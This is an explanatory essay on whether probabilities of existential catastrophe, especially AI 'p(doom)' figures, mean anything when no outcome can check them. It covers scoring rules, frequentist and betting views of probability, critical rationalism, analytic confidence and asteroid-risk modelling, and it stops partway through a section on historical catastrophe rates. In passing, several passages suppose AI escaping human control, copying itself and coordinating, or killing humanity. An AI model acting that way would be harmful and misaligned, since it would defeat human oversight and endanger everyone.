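# Are existential risk probabilities useful if they can never be checked?

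## What is being estimated and why it cannot be checked

An existential risk probability is an estimate of the chance that humanity will die out, or permanently lose its long-term prospects, within a given period. People have published such estimates for nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and, most prominently, artificial intelligence, using surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments or their own judgement. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, and the practice of giving such estimates became a matter of public dispute. No outcome will show which estimates were correct early enough for anyone to use the answer.

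The best-known statement of the critics' case is AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in July 2024 and reissued in autumn 2026. They argue that forecasts of existential risk from AI are guesses, because no past cases, tested theory or measurable track record support them. They add that policymakers take a guess more seriously than they should when it is expressed as a percentage.

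Defenders answer that everyone in the debate already has some view of how likely disaster is, and that they can state it more clearly with a number than with words like "unlikely" or "serious". Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, made this case in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay. Hickman argues that putting probabilities on unprecedented events helps people identify the developments that should worry them, and that this is useful to policymakers even when the numbers vary widely.

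### Endpoints and dates

Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same term for different questions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly that sense in 2002, and Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020) of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* presents both definitions. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) describes possibilities other than extinction, such as a nuclear war after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world.

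Extinction risk is the narrower risk that no humans, or almost none, survive. For its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, warns against comparing those results directly with Ord's published estimates, because Ord uses a broader concept and a deadline of 2120 rather than the tournament's 2100.

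These studies also ask about a milder outcome, a catastrophe, in which at least 10% of humanity dies within five years. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades, so Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* leaves open whether anything in recorded history would qualify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic from existential risk by the possibility of recovery, since survivors of a catastrophe can eventually rebuild and learn from what went wrong.

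P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often give it with no date or definition, but the definition can change the answer greatly. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62%, according to the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's median for an AI catastrophe by 2050, with the 10% death toll, was 2%. Either figure could be given as the probability that AI does something terrible by 2050, though the first is about thirty times the second.

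Reports can misstate an estimate's date as easily as its endpoint. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, but The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changed this to a chance of more than 10% by 2030. That shortens the window by about six years and makes the claim far more extreme.

Forecasters also usually leave unstated what they assume people will do about the danger in the meantime. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a study in which experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. The threshold for "catastrophic" was low by the standards above: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a better than 10% chance of reaching that threshold if nobody acts to reduce them. With pragmatic countermeasures, the number fell to five. So a person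 who gives a low p(doom) may think the danger is small, or may think it is large but expect others to deal with it.

Every existential risk estimate is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A credence can mix two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance, which Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates with the example of a die. Suppose someone has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but the person is also ignorant of what is on the hidden faces. Judging by the visible faces, the likelihood of rolling a star is 1/3. The evidence supports a confidence of only 1/6, because only one face is sure to have a star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because all three hidden faces might have one too. Lohn holds that ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI, so a bare "25%" doesn't show whether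 the speaker means likelihood, confidence or plausibility.

### How forecasters keep score

Weather forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Over many forecasts, a well-calibrated forecaster sees rain on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, and their other percentages match outcomes in the same way. Calibration alone is a weak test, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

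For this reason forecasters also use proper scoring rules, which are formulas for grading forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting their true credence. The two standard rules use the stated probability of rain, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry.

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = ln p if it rains, ln(1 − p) if it stays dry

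If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the logarithmic score is ln 0.7, or about −0.36. A perfect forecast scores zero on both, and a worse one gets a higher Brier score but a lower logarithmic score.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 90%, to sound decisive, gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, a forecaster with credence q who reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression in p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is exactly at p = q. The logarithmic score has the same property, but its penalty is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, whereas a Brier score never gets worse than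 1.

A score of 0.09 on one rainy day may reflect skill or luck, and we can begin to tell which only by averaging scores over many forecasts.

### Four obstacles to checking

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert predictions checkable by requiring an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting. The Financial Times columnist Tim Harford points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that all humans will die. Three other obstacles get confused with this obvious one, but they have different consequences.

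Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives. If people are alive on 1 January 2031, anyone can score the forecasts of extinction by the end of 2030. A forecaster who said 1% would get a Brier score of 0.0001, and one who said 10% would get 0.01. Lower Brier scores are better, so the lower forecast will always score better whenever someone is alive to check, even if 10% was the better estimate.

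Existential catastrophes short of extinction pose a similar problem. Many people might survive a totalitarian takeover, but, as Greaves points out, they could not know with certainty that it was permanent. They therefore could not be sure how to score a forecast of such a catastrophe.

Most people who make a forecast for 2100 will not live to see the result, and the decisions it bears on will be long past. This problem is not limited to extinction, since it also applies to forecasts of sea level in 2100. The delay may also affect how people forecast. In the 2022 tournament, participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when they are at less risk of being embarrassed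 by the result.

Even if the deadline were closer, a single outcome would be weak evidence about a probability. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by some date a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. Survival then has a 90% chance on the first view and 99% on the second. If humanity survives past the date, someone who trusted both forecasters equally at the start should now favour the lower estimate by only about 52 to 48, even though the two estimates differ tenfold.

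Probability forecasts are usually checked by pooling many of them, as with rain forecasts. This fails for very improbable events because they happen too rarely. Suppose there are a thousand forecasts of independent events, each with a true probability of one in a thousand. On average one event will happen, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If none does, a forecaster who said "one in a million" every time will look excellent.

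Forecasts on other subjects share some of these obstacles:

| Forecast | Nobody left to score it | Date too far off | One outcome barely tests it | Too rare for a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war within ten years | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Globally catastrophic asteroid impact by 2100 | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winner of the next election | No | No | Yes | No |

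An election forecaster who gave the loser a 70% chance was not necessarily wrong, since events with a 30% chance do happen. But elections recur, so a lasting bias, such as one towards incumbents, would become obvious after a few of them. Forecasters of nuclear war have only one conflict in which a country used the weapons, plus several close calls, to learn from. Hickman cites the analyst James Acton, who compares forecasting nuclear use to predicting a present-day American election using only the elections held before the country overhauled its electoral system in 1804. Acton still thinks it is worth trying.

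Nobody has scored a forecast of a civilisation-threatening asteroid impact, and probably nobody will this century. Yet the critics accept that scientists can estimate the probability of one by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and from the physics of large ones. Since being impossible to score does not discredit the asteroid estimate, it cannot by itself discredit an estimate for AI. The critics must also argue that nothing comparable supports the AI numbers.

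### What "useful" can mean

Someone who calls a probability useful may mean that it is accurate, can guide a choice, is clear to others, or can organise an argument. A probability can easily have one of these qualities without the others.

Harford retells a story about strategic planners at a mainframe computer maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures might have been perfectly accurate, but they could not guide the company's choice because it needed to know whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would supply that power. An inaccurate forecast can still lead to the right choice, as when a person who hears "60% chance of rain" when 90% would have been right still takes the umbrella.

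"One in a million" makes a speaker's view clear even if the speaker is badly wrong. Hickman objects that a word like "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use for the risk, does not. Probabilities can also help people organise an argument. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a 2026 tool that breaks p(doom) into a tree of threat pathways. Users put their own probability on each branch and see how far the total moves when they change an assumption. The tool can be good for organising an argument even if every number in it is inaccurate.

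The two camps are closer on some of these senses than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to existential risk forecasting as an academic activity, and they allow that it may help companies and other private decision makers. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, AI as Normal Technology calls quantitative forecasting good in general and mentions that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Hickman treats the spread of p(doom) figures as less important than identifying the precursors of catastrophe. They still disagree about public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want a government to show the people burdened by a policy that the number has a sound basis, while Hickman thinks a body of openly speculative cases can be enough to act on.

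## Whether an event that can happen only once has a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor call existential risk probabilities guesses. A more radical objection is that there is nothing to guess, because an event that can happen only once has no probability.

### Probability as frequency

This objection relies on frequentism, the view that a probability is the share of cases in which something happens. A 1/6 chance of rolling a four means that about one roll in six comes up four in the long run. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who developed one of the strictest forms of frequentism, accepted that it gives single cases no probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), he held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person, even if we know the person's health in detail. An insurer can work out what share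 of 40-year-old smokers die within a year, but for von Mises that figure describes only the group.

Humanity has only one history, and extinction by 2100 either happens in it or doesn't. So a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 can't be the share of histories in which extinction happens. More evidence wouldn't answer this objection to giving extinction a probability, because there would still be only one history.

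The objection rules out too much. If only actual trials count, a fair coin that someone tosses once and then melts down had a probability of heads of exactly 0 or 1. Von Mises avoided this by defining probability over an imaginary infinite sequence of trials. But every real sequence is finite, so by his standard "probability of death" is as meaningless for a million people as for one. Frequencies also depend on the choice of reference class. The share of people who live to 80 is different among men, among non-smokers and among philosophy professors, so a man who belongs to all three groups has three different frequencies to choose from when he decides how much to save for old age.

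People also use probabilities when no randomness is left. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of a coin that has already landed but is still under someone's hand. The coin is definitely heads or tails, yet it is sensible to say it has a 50% chance of being heads. The number describes the speaker's ignorance, and people can be ignorant about unique events as easily as about repeated ones.

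### Probability as a betting price

If a probability describes someone's state of mind, there should be a way to measure it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, proposed measuring it with bets, which work even if the event can't be repeated. On de Finetti's definition, your credence in an event is the price, in dollars, at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

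In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser describe a version without prices. They ask the reader to imagine choosing between two bets on the same prize. One pays if a certain foreign leader loses power this year, and the other pays if someone draws a red marble from an urn with 30 red marbles and 70 black ones. Anyone who prefers the urn must think the leader's fall is at most 30% likely. We can find a person's credence by changing the mix of marbles until they don't mind which bet they get.

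Ramsey, and later the statistician Leonard Savage, derived credences from preferences in general. Suppose someone rates a dry picnic at 10, a wet picnic at 0 and lunch at home at 7, and is indifferent between staying home and risking the picnic. Their credence in dry weather must then be (7 − 0)/(10 − 0), or 70%. Ramsey also showed how to get the ratings from the person's choices.

A person could still name any prices they liked, but one way to judge a set of credences is to check whether it allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses them money however things turn out. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that NASA will be first to land people on Mars, by 2050, a 25% chance that some other organisation will be first by then, and a 40% chance that anyone will get there by 2050. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but the first two cover exactly the same outcomes as the third and add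 up to 55%, not 40%.

A bettor can exploit this with tickets that pay $100. The bettor sells the person a NASA ticket for $30 and an "other organisation" ticket for $25, then buys an "anyone" ticket from them for $40. The person considers all three prices fair but is now $15 down.

| Outcome | Person collects | Person owes | Net result, with the $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lands first | $100 | $100 | −$15 |
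| Another organisation lands first | $100 | $100 | −$15 |
| Nobody lands by 2050 | $0 | $0 | −$15 |

A person is open to a trap like this if and only if their credences break the rules of probability. Philosophers have argued ever since about what follows from this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) argues that all arguments of this kind fail.

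The philosopher James Joyce reached the same conclusion by considering accuracy instead of money. Brier scores illustrate his result. If the person changes the three Mars credences from 30%, 25% and 40% to 25%, 20% and 45%, the credences become coherent, and their total Brier score improves by 0.0075 whichever of the three outcomes occurs. So we can tell without waiting until 2050 that the first set was worse than it needed to be.

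Coherence doesn't make credences accurate, though. Someone who gives human extinction by 2100 a 99% chance and survival 1% is coherent, and so is someone who gives extinction one chance in a million and survival the rest. No set of bets could guarantee either of them a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares coherent credences to consistent beliefs, which can still be false, and notes that the rules of probability supply no equivalent of truth for credences.

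### Settling a bet on extinction

A bet on extinction doesn't show how likely the bettor thinks it is, because he couldn't spend the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The price he paid for it is no guide to what he believed. The urn comparison fails for the same reason, since it also offers a prize that the winner wouldn't be alive to use.

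A bet on extinction can be arranged so that the pessimist gets paid first. An optimist might pay $90 today in return for the pessimist's promise to pay back $100 at the deadline if humanity is still there. A pessimist who gives extinction a 10% chance expects to repay 0.9 × $100 = $90, so the deal looks fair to them before interest. But the bet is really a loan, and interest can't be ignored over long periods. A 10% chance of extinction, spread evenly over 25 years, raises the interest rate the pessimist should consider fair by only about 0.4 percentage points a year. Doubts about whether the borrower will repay could easily hide an effect of that size.

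Philosophers usually define a credence by the odds a person regards as fair, whether or not that person ever bets. This gives "10% chance of extinction" a meaning. But it also removes the incentive to be careful that made betting attractive, since people who never have to pay can name odds carelessly.

### Alexander's defence

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended probabilities for unique events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). One of his arguments is that people wrongly take a probability as a claim about how much the speaker knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin with an unknown bias, and an unfamiliar process whose two possible results someone has labelled "heads" and "tails" without revealing which is which. The chance of heads is 50% in each case, although we know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the last. Similarly,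 a philosopher of religion and a bored teenager can both answer "I'm not sure" when asked whether God exists. Alexander thinks we should ask the speaker if we want to know how much thought is behind an answer.

Alexander also points to forecasters with good records. Suppose Samotsvety, a well-calibrated team of top forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Other good forecasters would independently arrive at a similar number, and it would rise or fall sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better over the years than one who used random numbers. Alexander sees no reason to deny that a number with these properties is the probability of impeachment. He suggests that anyone who objects to the word "probability" can call it a "shmrobability", and he gives a 20% shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100.

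The impeachment example refutes the claim that numbers for one-off events are always empty, but the argument from it to AI is weaker. We trust the 17% because the team has answered many similar political questions, whereas nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinctions. Estimates of extinction risk also don't converge in the way he describes, and no trader can profit from a correct one. His 20% is therefore a credence, like the 17%, but it lacks most of the properties that made the 17% useful.

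A modern frequentist could even accept the 17%. In the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, one speaker defends frequentism as the study of how well methods for forming beliefs perform. On that version, a single event can have a probability if the number comes from a method that works well over many cases. Older frequentists rejected single-case probabilities altogether, but a frequentist of this kind would ask only for a track record, which is much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

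Alexander's other main point is a reply to the complaint that probabilities have become a substitute for reasoning. He says a probability is the output of reasoning, which may be a formal model, months of thought or a quick hunch. Someone who mentions that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% is doing the same thing as someone who mentions that climatologists believe in global warming. They aren't making an argument, but they are reporting that a knowledgeable person has found some arguments convincing, and the listener can read those arguments. This is a good defence of quoting the number, because it gives the number only as much authority as Bengio's arguments and expertise deserve.

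### Whether total ignorance means 50%

Alexander makes one claim that doesn't hold up. He writes that someone with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a probability of 50%. This is an application of the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities:

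| Possibilities, each equally likely | Chance that AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity; it doesn't | 1/2 |
| AI destroys humanity; AI leaves people alive but permanently powerless; neither | 1/3 |
| AI destroys humanity with a disease; AI destroys it in some other way; it doesn't destroy it | 2/3 |

A person who knows nothing has no reason to prefer one list of possible outcomes to another, so ignorance alone can't single out 50%. Terrence Fine made this general objection to the principle of indifference in 1973. Alexander's mystery process with hidden labels avoids the objection only because someone assigned the labels arbitrarily and kept them secret, which makes "heads" and "tails" interchangeable in a way that "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't destroy the world" are not.

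Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg replied to Alexander in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of their philosophy podcast. They call it insane to use 50% to mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". Some philosophers think a person who knows nothing about a question should give a range of probabilities, or none.

The mistake weakens Alexander's case only a little, because he doesn't think anyone is in this position. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted a very long time, so he expects them to start well below 50%. But he also suggests that anyone who rejects 50% must be drawing on knowledge. The table shows that this doesn't follow, because someone equally ignorant could get 1/3 or 2/3 by listing the possibilities differently.

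### Criticising explanations instead of weighing them

Masrani and Chugg are critical rationalists. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then try to refute them. Masrani explains his position most fully in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of his correspondence with someone named Mauricio. He accepts Bayesian statistics, which is his own research area in machine learning, but objects to numbers that aren't constrained by any data, real or simulated.

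Masrani's example is Toby Ord's statement in *The Precipice* that experts see roughly a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. Masrani imagines replying that he too is an expert and puts the chance at 0.00001%. A third expert then gives another number. Nobody has learned anything, because each has stated a degree of confidence without giving a reason the others could examine.

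Masrani also argues that good forecasting records don't show that future events have objective probabilities. Of 37 predictions that Alexander made for 2019 with 80% confidence, 31 came true. Masrani takes this to show that Alexander is good at judging his own confidence, which a few hundred pub quiz questions would also have shown. Bayesians can accept this, since they already regard a credence as a fact about a person. Knowing that someone's 80% predictions usually come true is still useful when they make another on a similar subject.

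The most distinctive critical-rationalist argument concerns future knowledge. Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. Masrani therefore rejects probabilities for events that depend on what people will discover, such as superintelligent AI or the mass starvation that Malthus predicted. He still accepts them for volcanic eruptions, which will presumably happen whatever people learn.

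Mauricio replies that people can't predict most of the future but aren't completely clueless about it either. This seems right, since we can be fairly confident that somebody will invent a better battery in the next ten years without knowing how it will work. It can also be reasonable to hold a credence now even if we may learn more later. Ord gives the example of a lift with a frayed cable, where the risk drops to zero once someone has inspected the cable and found it sound. It was still sensible to worry before the inspection. But Popper's argument still gives us a reason to expect credences about far-off technology to be poor, even if it is legitimate to have them.

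The physicist David Deutsch, whom Masrani quotes at length, argues that the betting account of probability is circular. On that account, a rational person should have one credence and not another because with a different one they would be likely to lose bets, but "likely" is the word that needed explaining. The Dutch book argument avoids this circularity because someone with incoherent credences can be made certain to lose. The circularity is still a problem for anyone who wants to go beyond coherence and show that 10% is a better credence than 1%.

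Deutsch and Masrani want people to invent options and criticise them until only one is left, instead of weighing probabilities. Alexander imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer is about to land. He argued that a president who alerts the military, but not the banana plantations, must think an attack is more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani says the president doesn't need to make that judgement, because alerting banana plantations is an idea that fails under criticism. The method also encourages people to look for new options. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit a job, he suggested part-time work or a leave of absence instead of comparing the value of staying with the value of leaving.

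Masrani still thinks people should act on the danger from AI, because the option of doing nothing has not survived criticism from people like Alexander.

Masrani's method is hard to apply to decisions that can't wait until one explanation is left. In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Much of the evidence also fitted a drug dealer or some other rich recluse. Intelligence officers had run out of practical ways to learn more, and every week of delay made it more likely that the occupants would notice the surveillance. Masrani could answer that Obama needed to criticise the options, not settle on an explanation. But an obvious criticism of a raid was that bin Laden might not be there, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge how serious that criticism was without some idea of how likely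 he was to be absent.

### Probability and confidence

Obama's advisers gave him estimates from 30% or 40% up to 95% that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. Obama complained that the numbers disguised the uncertainty, and settled on about 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the discussion went wrong because the participants confused the probability that bin Laden was there with the analysts' confidence in their estimates.

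By confidence they mean how far an analyst believes they have a sound basis for an estimate. An analyst might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election because careful polling shows a tied race, or because the analyst hasn't looked into it. In a later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), divide confidence into three parts:

- how reliable the available evidence is, meaning how little the estimate depends on what the analyst assumed at the start;
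- how wide the range of reasonable opinion is;
- how much the estimate is likely to change in response to new information.

How much an estimate could change with new information matters most for deciding when to act. Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound. In one case, they have exhausted their sources, and in a month their estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, there is a 15% chance that they will learn he is definitely not there, a 35% chance that they will learn he definitely is, and a 50% chance that they will learn nothing (0.15 × 0% + 0.35 × 100% + 0.5 × 70% = 70%). The average future estimate is 70% in both cases, as coherence requires, but Obama would have had much more reason to wait in the second.

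At least one kind of "meta-probability", or probability about a probability, has a clear meaning. Analysts can say how likely their estimate is to change by a certain date, and others can later check whether it did. This is a counterexample to Alexander's claim that meta-probabilities are not well defined outside some toy situations.

People also seem able to use these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals three imaginary decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue, and randomly varied the probability and each part of confidence. Each of these factors affected the answers. Telling respondents that the estimate could change had at least twice as much effect on their wish to gather more information as on any of their other judgements. The scenarios were short and written, so we can't tell from them how large the effects would be in a real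 crisis.

A probability of AI catastrophe can leave out a lot about how confident the forecasters are. Lohn uses the example of a group of worried forecasters in one study who gave a 25% probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They might have had strong evidence on both sides, with weights of 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.75 against. Or they might have had almost none, with weights of 0.001 for and 0.003 against, and the remaining 0.996 representing ignorance. Both cases give 25%, because the probability is the weight for catastrophe divided by the combined weight for and against.

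Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser's distinction with approval. They think AI risk forecasts do badly on two of its three parts, because the evidence is poor and the range of reasonable opinion is wide. The third part is responsiveness. If little evidence is likely to arrive that could change anyone's mind, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, then the estimates are stable and there is little value in waiting for better ones, but the stability doesn't make them more accurate.

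Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't deny that unique events can have probabilities, though Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology when the essay first came out. In its notes on further reading, AI as Normal Technology links to Alexander's defence and largely agrees with it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their objection as an empirical one about the forecasts that exist now. They accept that this could change in theory, but they don't expect it to.

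## Where an estimate could get its authority: past cases, theory or judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor's empirical objection works by elimination. Their essay for AI as Normal Technology doesn't number its premises, but the argument amounts to this:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with the frequency of similar past events, with a model that both of them trust, or with a good record of past judgements.
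2. No class of past events is similar enough to human extinction from AI to supply a frequency.
3. Nobody has a trustworthy model from which to deduce its probability.
4. Nobody has shown skill at judging events of this kind.
5. Therefore the published probabilities are guesses.

Motor insurers base their estimates on past cases. These estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurers look at, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. To illustrate an estimate based on theory, the essay uses a fictional case in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two in three. He can be this exact because he has worked out that the thief is searching six busts for a hidden jewel.

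Premise 4 depends on whether anyone can measure skill at forecasting rare events, which is a separate question. Moving from "guesses" to "useless for policy" also requires the premise that governments owe the public a justification. Premises 2 and 3 are easiest to judge by comparison with asteroid impact, the only existential risk whose estimates the essay accepts.

### How astronomers estimate asteroid risk

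Astronomers start by counting asteroids. US government sensors record objects a few metres wide exploding in the atmosphere several times a year (Boslough, 2024, *The threat from cosmic flotsam*). Telescopes find larger asteroids in space. Surveys miss small, dark asteroids more often than big, bright ones, so astronomers correct the counts for those probably missed.

Next they fit size against frequency. The number of asteroids wider than D falls roughly as D^−β, so if β is 2, asteroids ten times as wide are a hundred times as rare. The slope β varies with size. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of near-Earth asteroids, puts it at about 2.5 to 2.8 for asteroids under 40 metres, 1.5 between 40 and about 270 metres, and 2.6 for the largest.

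| Asteroids wider than | Estimated number near Earth | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6.5 million | 40 years |
| 140 m | 20,000 | 20,000 years |
| 1 km | 830 | 640,000 years |

The impact times come from multiplying the number of asteroids by the chance that a typical one hits the Earth. For an asteroid a kilometre wide, that chance is about 1.9 in a billion per year. With 830 such asteroids, the expected number of impacts per year is 830 × 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is one impact every 640,000 years.

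This works out at 1 in 6,400 per century. But *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) reports that astronomers have already found 90–95% of the asteroids this large. None of those has a meaningful chance of hitting us, so the remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5–10% and is between 1 in 64,000 and 1 in 128,000 per century.

Extrapolating from small impacts would work rather badly. Starting with one 10-metre impact every 40 years and assuming a slope of 2.6 all the way up, we would expect a kilometre-wide impact only every 6 million years, which is about ten times too rare. Even the starting figure is doubtful, since fireball records suggest that 10-metre impacts happen about four times as often as *NEOMOD 3* implies. Astronomers know the rate of kilometre-wide impacts better than the rate of 10-metre ones, although they have never seen a kilometre-wide impact,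 because they can see nearly all the large asteroids before any of them hits.

Some estimates made decades apart are also close. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) compares calculations of how often asteroids over 140 metres hit the Earth. One from 1958 gave 4.6 in 100,000 per year and two from the 2020s gave 4 in 100,000, although others range from 1 to 50 in 100,000. Nugent and colleagues also simulated five million asteroids over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which implied a rate of 9 in 100,000 per year.

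Physics can even supply a probability for a single asteroid. In January 2025 three separate systems put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in December 2032 at 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.4%, according to *The Impact Hazard Assessment for Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*.

The last step, deciding how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe, is much less certain. Boslough describes a 1994 assessment that put the threshold between 0.5 and 3 km and assumed that anything larger would kill a quarter of the world's people. By the slopes above, asteroids over 0.5 km hit the Earth roughly forty times as often as those over 3 km, so the choice of threshold can change the estimated risk fortyfold. Global effects account for most of the long-term risk, but Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues (2019) reported in *Sensitivity to Uncertainty in Asteroid Risk Assessment (Global Effects)*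 that the standard model of these effects was based entirely on assumptions and was not tied to specific physics.

Later simulations have estimated some of the physical effects of asteroid impacts. Dai and Timmermann (2025), in *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions*, found that dust from a 500-metre asteroid could cool the world by 4°C and cut rainfall by 15%. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* estimates that an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs would have caused a mass extinction at only about 13% of possible impact sites, mainly because most rocks contain too little material that turns to soot.

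None of this shows whether people would survive. They might deflect the asteroid or store enough food to get through the winter, or they might make things worse. *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold* (Baum, 2018) discusses the possibility that a government mistakes an impact for a nuclear attack and retaliates. So although the estimated chance of a large impact is well founded, any estimate of the chance that it would end humanity still depends on judgement.

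### Where the method fails

One war in which nuclear weapons were used and several close calls are too few cases to show how often a crisis turns nuclear. The physical effects of the weapons are easier to estimate, because governments tested many of them.

Historians can count natural epidemics, but that record is not a safe guide to engineered ones. A natural pathogen that kills too many of its hosts runs out of hosts to infect, but someone designing a weapon would try to get around such limits.

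The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows that extrapolation can be very unreliable even with plenty of data. Researchers have catalogued the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the numbers follow a power law. Extending that power law to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. Over that range, a change of 0.5 in the slope would change the answer about 3,000-fold, and the measured slope varied by more than that during the 50 years.

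Neither past cases nor theory gives much support to estimates of existential risk from AI. AI systems have caused too few deaths to extrapolate from, and the systems that caused them are not the kind people fear. Some researchers estimate the computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this assumption is far shakier than anything in asteroid modelling, and that it gives no information about whether people would lose control of the resulting AI.

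### How much the reference class matters

Some forecasters have looked for comparable past cases. The blog post *analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* counts wars, famines and epidemics that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade. There have been 11 since 1500, or about 2% a year. Events ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare, which implies a rate of 0.2% a year for catastrophes that kill 10%, or about 5% over 25 years. The author then adds 10 percentage points for AI, based on a judgement that AI can copy itself and coordinate, as past causes of catastrophe could.

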